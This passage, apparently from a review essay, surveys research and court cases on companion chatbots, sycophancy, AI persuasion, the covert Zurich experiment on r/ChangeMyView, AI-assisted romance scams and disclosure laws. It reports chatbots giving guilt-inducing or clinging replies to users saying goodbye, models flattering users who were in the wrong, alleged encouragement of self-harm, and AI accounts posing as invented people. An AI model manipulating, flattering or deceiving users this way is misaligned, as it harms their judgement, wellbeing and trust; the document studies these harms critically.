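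It is harder to say whether feeling heard involves a false belief. One statement used to measure this feeling was "The chatbot put itself in my shoes." A participant who agreed might have meant only that the replies suited her situation, or she might have believed that the program had imagined being her. If many participants believed this, part of the benefit depends on the kind of mistake Sparrow attributes to owners of robot dogs. The researchers could have distinguished the two interpretations by asking participants whether the chatbot understood them or only wrote as if it did.

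A chatbot may also be a poor substitute for regular human contact. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which people who texted a companion chatbot every day got less relief from loneliness than people who texted a human partner chosen at random. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

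### Four weeks of conversation

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for.

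The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and time with other people on a scale from 0 to 5. They also measured emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. Average dependence after the first week was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people (the regression coefficient was −0.02 for both). Fang and colleagues point out that they had no comparison group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could have caused either result.

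The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence, but the differences were small. People assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects (a coefficient of 0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). This counts against the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

After adjusting for time spent talking, the researchers found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The adjustment makes this result harder to interpret, because the voices also made people talk for longer. Participants with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. The adjusted figures estimate what would happen if both groups talked for the same amount of time, but an app with an appealing voice will usually get more of its users' time.

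*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a larger set of trials, with 3,534 people, in which researchers altered a chatbot's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first but enjoyed them less over the four weeks. Yet signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future both increased. Enjoyment and attachment were greatest when the model was only moderately relationship-seeking.

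Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. This is compatible with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues found, since a conversation can make someone feel better for an evening without improving their health over a month. The results fit attachment better than deception, because people who enjoyed the chatbot less still wanted more of it. But false belief may also have contributed, since participants came to see the relationship-seeking models more as friends than as tools, and their views about whether AI in general is conscious shifted.

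### Averages and heavy users

Much of the reported harm is among heavy users. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end (a coefficient of 0.03) and socialized less with other people (−0.05). They also showed more dependence (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04). The researchers controlled for each person's starting score, but they did not assign how long people talked to the chatbot. A man whose marriage broke up in the second week might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and the figures would look the same as if the chatbot had made him lonely.

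Participants in this trial averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for several hours every night.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The use of chatbots for company persisted and became somewhat more common. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots and described their relationship with them, the number whose description involved companionship rose from 173 to 217.

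Chatbot use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end. Zhang and colleagues did find an indirect link. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who did so a year later had lower well-being. The indirect effect was −0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ). On a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that would be less than half a point.

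The study suggests that chatbots lower well-being by taking the place of human company. Intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But the second survey measured chatbot use, human company and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Moving to a new city, for example, may lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

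Averages may also hide opposite effects. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which users of AI companions reported higher well-being, most clearly if they were very lonely. These very lonely users could be both the most likely to benefit and the most likely to become dependent. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependence and the loss of human contact as documented for some groups of users, but says nobody has yet measured them as causal effects across the population.

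### Replies that delay a goodbye

A chatbot can prolong a conversation by the way it replies when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving or ignored the goodbye.

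On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative. The share was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote mental health, produced no manipulative replies.

No human user was saying goodbye in this test, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The test shows how the apps respond to a typical farewell, not how often their users encounter such replies. In three other, earlier chatbot datasets, people used a farewell expression in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations. The test also can't show whether anyone at these companies wanted the clinging replies. A model that plays a devoted character may produce them without anyone intending it. On the functional account, the question is instead whether a company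 kept a chatbot because such replies made users stay longer.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
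| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, though the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. The multiple is large partly because people who received an ordinary goodbye hardly stayed at all.

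All the participants knew they were talking to an AI companion, and they do not seem to have stayed because they believed it had feelings. Of the manipulative replies, the plea of need made the strongest claim about feelings but kept people chatting for the shortest time. The hint that there was more to say did not mention feelings and worked by making people curious. Some people stayed to object, including one who wrote, "weirdo..." Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement, although guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

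Politeness was another reason people kept replying after saying goodbye. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people sent at least one more message. In 43 per cent, the person replied courteously, and in 75 per cent the person repeated that they were leaving. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. People can say goodbye politely out of habit, as when they wish Alexa goodnight, without believing that leaving would hurt a machine.

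An extra minute does little harm, though it could be harmful if it happens every night. The replies may also drive users away. In a final experiment, people found manipulative farewells more objectionable and said they would be more likely to stop using the app, particularly when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

### Flattering answers

People also ask chatbots whether they have behaved well, and the answers are often too kind. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users and flatter them "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 language models on more than 11,000 prompts. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where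 the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot approved of what they had done and the other did not. Those who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply.

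The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The gap therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Criticism from the other chatbot may have made some participants more willing to apologise, while flattery had little effect on the rest.

One of the experiments tested whether it matters who people think is speaking. The researchers showed 801 people an AI-written reply to an imagined quarrel, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply more if they thought a human had written it, but the flattery affected judgement about equally in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference either.

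Any false belief here is about the quarrel. In the imagined cases, most forum users who considered the quarrel had judged the person to be in the wrong, so a participant who came away feeling justified disagreed with them. Nobody independently judged the real quarrels, so some of those participants may have been in the right, and the chatbot would have been correct to approve.

People could also misjudge the adviser. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery influenced people more if they thought the adviser was objective. Training on people's ratings can make a chatbot tend to take the user's side, because people rate flattering answers more highly. But a user who knows she is consulting a machine may still think it has no reason to take her side. In the experiments, people also said they were more likely to return to the flattering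 chatbot.

### Cases that never reached a verdict

The worst reported harms are to teenagers, and results from the adults in these experiments are a poor guide to how chatbots affect teenagers. Participants averaged 40 years old in the MIT and OpenAI trial and about the same in the studies by De Freitas and colleagues. Researchers could not ethically expose a troubled child to a chatbot they expected to be dangerous, so most of what is publicly known about such cases comes from lawsuits.

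Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports her claims that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company neither notified her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the suit alleged the relationship made him withdraw from his family. According to court documents, he messaged a chatbot just before his death, and it encouraged him to "come home".

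These allegations could be true even if he knew the character was not a real woman. A boy can become dangerously attached to something he knows is a program, and a service can fail to respond to a crisis whatever its user believes. But an invitation to "come home" could also encourage a confused belief about being together after death, and we can no longer find out from him how he understood it.

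In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public when Duffy reported the agreement. The cases ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm or whether the companies were liable. Google has said it had no part in designing or managing Character.AI's model. In autumn 2025, Character.AI had announced that it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

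Character.ai still faced a lawsuit from Kentucky's attorney general after the settlements. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a newly unredacted version of the complaint, which alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, but the company had added safety measures by then, so this result is weak evidence about what the chatbots did earlier.

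Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that month. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions its revenue problems and the lawsuits. Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and users' data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They reserved their right to object and repeated claims about the company's conduct. The court has not ruled on those claims, and the bankruptcy may make it less likely that any court will.

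In 2025, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority did reach a finding about a companion chatbot, and fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, 5 million euros. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's personal data, had not explained that use adequately, and had no effective way of checking users' ages, although Luka said the service was not for children. The finding concerned what the company does with the things people confide, which Natale says a friendly voice helps to hide. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika's professions of affection deceived anyone or made them lonelier.

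## Effects on people who meet machines unawares

Unlike Replika's users, members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million people, did not choose to talk to a program. Members post an opinion, invite strangers to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there through accounts that looked like those of ordinary members.

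### The accounts on r/ChangeMyView

The anonymous draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the researchers' method. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For "generic" replies, language models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 contributions. A model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the third kind. The system generated 16 candidate replies per post, another model selected one in a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

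Counts of the comments differ. The draft mentions 1,061 posts that the accounts answered, while 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in an archive that Reddit later let the forum's moderators release.

Many of these comments described invented personal experiences. According to 404 Media, one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another opposed Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, and that 65 per cent appealed to personal experience.

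Such claims matter more in some debates than in others. The argument that paying physics teachers more would breed resentment among English teachers is equally strong whoever makes it. But a survivor's account of how he felt twenty years later is evidence only if the survivor exists. A reader who gave weight to an invented account had a false belief about the subject of the debate as well as about who was writing.

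The researchers were also more directly involved in these falsehoods than Jones and Bergen were in those told in their Turing tests, because a member of the Zurich team read every comment before it was posted. Approving "I'm a male survivor" for publication is much like signing a letter that somebody else drafted, so it comes close to lying on the traditional definition.

The researchers measured persuasion by counting deltas, which users award to replies that change their minds. Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent, and replies from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for other members' direct replies. Tailoring replies to the poster's age and politics therefore made little difference.

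The comparison with human members is less secure. The team discarded more than half of the posts because someone had since deleted them, leaving 478. If people who had changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up, the rates would be too high. The human figure also includes hasty comments, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the accounts with experienced members who had earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised replies outperformed 98 per cent of those members. The researchers did not report separate results for replies with an invented life story, so it is unclear how much the stories helped.

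The draft adds that no member ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments, but some may have suspected it without posting about it.

### What moderators and ethicists objected to

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) records both sides' arguments. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that people on this forum ask others to argue with them. The moderators replied that the researchers had not asked them first and that the accounts had manipulated members rather than only observing them. They pointed to a list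 of studies they had gladly helped with.

The researchers' point about the forum is their best one, because its members do want their views challenged. But the members asked for this under rules that excluded AI, so their invitation didn't extend to the researchers' accounts. The researchers do seem to have seen that consent mattered. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for guessing a poster's age and politics, which falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent".

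Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, and said that members' reactions showed it had done harm. The university replied that the project yielded important insights and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Neither side measured the harm. Members reacted after learning of the experiment, so their reactions show the distress of finding out. Someone who confided in a supposed fellow survivor and never learned it was a machine would not have felt that distress, but might still have grounds for complaint.

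A research ethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compares the forum to a school, where researchers would ask the administration before starting a study. The ethicist also thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk. The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers also apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

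### How persuasive current systems are

Better evidence on persuasion comes from people who agreed to take part in research. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, conducted on 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

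| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paid online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, picked the proposals themselves and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p.

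The researchers did not tell participants what their partner was or ask what they thought it was. Many may have guessed that it was a machine, since the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The experiments therefore measure how well a partner persuades people who haven't been told what it is, rather than how well a machine persuades people who believe it is human.

One result suggests that the AI did not persuade people by seeming human. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, but its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues think this drop explains the lost advantage, because across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The claims did not have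 to be true, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation with a persuasive machine may change a vote if it takes place the day before an election, but it seems to have little effect by the following year.

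### Fraud that depends on friendship

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster contacts a stranger, perhaps with a text that seems to have reached the wrong number, and spends weeks becoming a friend or sweetheart before recommending a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run these scams. Most were low-level workers, many of them trafficking survivors whom the syndicates had forced to take part. The researchers cite estimates that over four years criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams.

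The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, translated into languages they did not speak, or asked for a more upper-class tone. Nobody described a fully automated scam. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, and that senior staff always handled the final stage, when the victim hands over the money.

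To see whether a program could do the middle stage alone, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers message two partners on WhatsApp for a week. They told the volunteers that both partners were people, but one was a language model with invented memories, typing errors and offline hours. The volunteers trusted the program more and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent did so for the program and 18 per cent for the human.

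That gap amounts to about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, who probably had less practice and less at stake than someone facing violence for missing a quota. The experiment shows that a program can keep up a false identity for a week with people who have no reason to expect one, which no Turing test had tried. Some volunteers briefly had doubts, usually because their partner knew so much. The three safety filters that the researchers tested flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because each message, read on its own, was just kind.

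Victims of existing scams are already wrong about who is writing to them. One trafficked worker posed as a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, having learned that most men wouldn't ask for details. If a program took over the role, the victim would also be wrong in thinking he was writing to a person, but he would lose the same money. The main difference would be that the syndicate could write to more men at once.

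### Miscounting opinions

Automated accounts in political discussion can mislead readers without saying anything false about the issue. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the account that had written "as a Black man" also blamed the West for the war in Ukraine. Someone who read both comments might have counted one more supporter for each view, although neither comment expressed a person's view. That reader would have misjudged public opinion even if both arguments were sound.

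The Zurich accounts are better documented than others because the people who ran them admitted it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports from 2024 of operations that generated comments and fake personas but sometimes failed to attract much attention. These reports show that people use AI this way, but they are weak evidence of how many voters it reaches or sways.

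People who run opinion surveys can also mistake a machine's answers for a person's. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that participants in online studies say they routinely use language models to complete the studies, although one leading recruitment website advertises "100% human" participants. Some participants use the models only to tidy up their wording, while others let the models answer for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also examines agents that can operate a web browser and fill in a questionnaire themselves.

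Suppose that a poll of 1,000 people would split evenly between two candidates. If programs that all favour one candidate supply 50 of the answers, and the other 950 still divide evenly, that candidate gets 525 votes, or 52.5 per cent. Nobody would find this odd, because it is within the usual margin of error for a poll of that size. But unlike ordinary sampling error, this error would not shrink if the pollster asked more people in the same way.

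*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) argues that the usual checks for careless or inconsistent answers may miss such programs, because models express plausible preferences well. It recommends adding problems that people from different backgrounds would reason about differently, and looking for suspiciously fast answers. Speed is an unreliable sign because a program can delay its answers, as those in the Turing tests and the WhatsApp experiment did. *A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends asking participants directly about AI, recording their keystrokes and including open-ended questions. Much of the evidence about chatbots comes from the same recruitment websites, so it is exposed to the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for this reason.

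### Suspicion of genuine strangers

After the Reddit experiment, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The same question underlies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning about "counterfeit people", and it concerns people no machine has fooled. A real survivor who tells his story on the forum may now be disbelieved, much as colloquial writing on the invented platform stopped being evidence of a human author once bots learned to copy it.

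Experiments on a related effect began in 2019, when Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to judge the profiles of Airbnb hosts. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), people trusted the hosts about equally whether all the profiles were labelled human or all were labelled AI. When the labels were mixed, they trusted the hosts with AI labels less. Researchers call this the "replicant effect". *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) notes that it occurred even though people had written all the text, so suspicion of AI use can reduce trust in people who did their own writing.

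Later research has mostly found a similar penalty. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists examples from chats, online dating and email. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that in all of them, disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, whether or not participants already suspected it. It also describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful when they were labelled as AI-made. That result may reflect a preference for human art more than distrust.

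Readers often rely on the wrong signs to identify machines, so their suspicion falls on the wrong people and does more damage. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* mentions wordiness and grammatical mistakes as such signs. The Finnish judge made a similar error in taking a missing comma as proof that the writer was human. A person who writes carefully may seem more like a machine than a machine told to write carelessly.

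Other studies, including *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, found no penalty. The LinkedIn paper cites research from 2024 in which AI labels did not always make a text less credible, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that such labels do not make messages less persuasive. These results need not contradict the experiments on trust, because a reader can think less of a writer and still accept the argument.

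These experiments measure trust in a particular text, or in its writer, when a reader suspects or knows that AI was involved. They don't show that trust would decline across society, which would require people to become warier of strangers in general, including those whose messages arouse no suspicion. Someone who trusts three of ten profiles less because they look suspicious might trust the other seven as much as before, or even a little more because they seem genuine by comparison.

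The early Airbnb result is also evidence against a steady decline, since trust was normal when every profile carried an AI label. Perhaps people penalise AI only while it is unusual enough to stand out. However, most of this research is about people who get help with their writing, such as Airbnb hosts, who are real people with a flat to let. It may not apply to a forum where there might be no person at all.

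Some loss of trust would also be justified. Cameron Jones told UC San Diego that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article likewise argues that the Reddit experiment broke trust that was already misplaced. If one account in ten is a bot, a member who used to be certain about all of them is right to be less sure. The people behind the other nine are still harmed, because she now hesitates to believe their stories too.

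r/ChangeMyView's own records could help to settle whether this has happened there. The Zurich team calculated how often human replies earned deltas in the year before the experiment and while it was running, and found no significant difference, but at that time members did not know about the bots. Someone could extend the calculation past 26 April 2025, when they found out. Other changes on the forum would make a small drop hard to interpret, but if human replies had suddenly become much less persuasive that week, Gilbert's worry would have more than experiments on profiles behind it.

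## Disclosure rules and whether disclosure works

The usual legal remedy for machines that pass for human is disclosure, telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Disclosure is easy to give and corrects a mistake about who is speaking, but it can change people's behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour depended on that mistake. Experiments suggest that this dependence varies a good deal between cooperating with a machine, accepting its arguments and growing fond of it.

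### Cooperation and persuasion

In an early experiment in 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. The partner was either a person or a program, and the researchers told players either the truth or a falsehood about which it was. The programs were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players were told they were playing a program. Players stayed biased against the program even as it went on cooperating. The label's effect is not surprising, because the sensible move in this game depends on what one expects from the other player.

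The persuasiveness of a policy argument depends much less on who makes it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by an estimated 0.1 points compared with no label (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 2.0).

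Nearly 95 per cent of the participants who saw the label believed it, so they had not overlooked it. Many of them must also have learned something from it, because only 31 per cent of those who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message. Older participants may have been an exception, as they were about three points less persuaded by a message labelled as AI than by the same message labelled as human.

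The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists earlier experiments in which people liked vaccine messages less, or judged identical arguments less persuasive, when the label named an AI. These results may still be compatible with the later finding, because Gallegos and colleagues point out that how people rate a political message does not reliably show whether it changes their minds.

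The messages in this experiment relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers can weigh whoever supplies them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more, but they doubt that anyone would write such appeals if the law required a label. If they are right, labels have the benefit of deterring these appeals. The Zurich account, for example, could not have argued "as a Black man" under a notice that it was a program. Experiments that change only the label and keep the message the same cannot measure this benefit.

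### Disclosing the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label modelled on what European law now requires. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a program that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. The second group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The third group's card also quoted the program's instructions, which included the position to argue for, the method to use, and an order to conceal its aim.

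| Notice | Shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the program's instructions | 6.3 |

The label could hardly have made much difference, because at least 98 per cent of every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 per cent of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. Learning the program's purpose, by contrast, roughly halved the effect, and the estimated effect was smaller for all 60 policies in the study. People who read the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign's methods, although they were not significantly angrier.

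Participants may have reacted partly to the order to conceal, which would make most people suspicious. A plainer notice that the chatbot wants to persuade them might have less effect, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a voter at home could close the window as soon as the notice appeared. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may wear off as people get used to such notices, and that a campaign could misreport its purpose unless somebody checked.

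### Closeness under a label

The best experiment on attachment gives a mixed result. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had German students and an unseen partner take turns answering increasingly personal questions for about 15 minutes. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, some from people and some from a language model playing invented students. Participants then showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

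Among the 334 people who answered the emotional questions with a partner labelled as human or AI, closeness averaged 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label. The AI label reduced closeness whether a human or an AI had written the partner's answers. Closeness still grew by about 1.0 under the AI label, compared with 1.2 under the human label, so more than half of the final gap existed before the emotional questions began. The AI label seems to have made people feel less close at the start and write shorter answers.

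The result also does not depend on people forgetting the label. The partner's answers described a 25-year-old student with a name and a field of study. People who had been told the partner was an AI could treat this as fiction, but they still grew closer to it, much as the readers in Rodogno's argument grieve for Anna Karenina.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study with broadly similar results, in which people felt more heard when they believed a reply came from a human. But when the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard, perhaps because the AI's replies were good enough to make up for the label.

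Attachment can grow from things that a label doesn't change, such as attentive replies, habit and the relief of having told somebody. This fits Natale's prediction about labels, although the initial coolness suggests that labels have a bit more effect than he expected. The evidence is weakest for the people lawmakers worry about most. Kleinert and colleagues excluded students with mental health problems, and their participants spent only 15 minutes with prepared answers, whereas users of a companion may spend months with a system that responds to what they write.

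### Reminders

Several American states require companion chatbots to repeat, during a conversation, the notice that they are AI. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argued in WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know the companion is an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growth of an emotional attachment. His argument depends on users being more affected by a fact they already know when they are reminded of it, so it can apply even if they are not mistaken about anything.

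Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt this in an opinion paper of February 2026. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. Like Natale, they point out that people become attached to chatbots they know to be machines. Some confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or tell others at school. Reminding them that it is a machine could encourage them to confide more, and since confiding tends to increase closeness, this could strengthen the attachment.

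They also fear that reminders will hurt users, who can feel both supported by a companion and sad that it isn't human. A lonely person may feel lonelier when told that the one thing that helps is not a person. In the worst case, Campos-Castillo warns, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own, a wish that one young person expressed in their last message before dying by suicide.

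These are inferences from research on attachment, and the two researchers say that finding the best way to remind people remains a research priority. The young person's message shows that such a wish can occur, but not that a reminder causes it. Their argument is stronger against the timing legislators have chosen. If a reminder does the most harm when someone is distressed, a timer that runs regardless of the conversation will sometimes trigger one then.

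A three-hour timer may also rarely go off. In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers, even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day, so most of them would have seen only the opening notice. The reminder would reach people who talk for whole evenings, so researchers should test it on them. They could randomly assign consenting heavy users to a reminder every hour, every three hours or only at the start, and measure both distress and attachment over several months.

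### The rules and what they target

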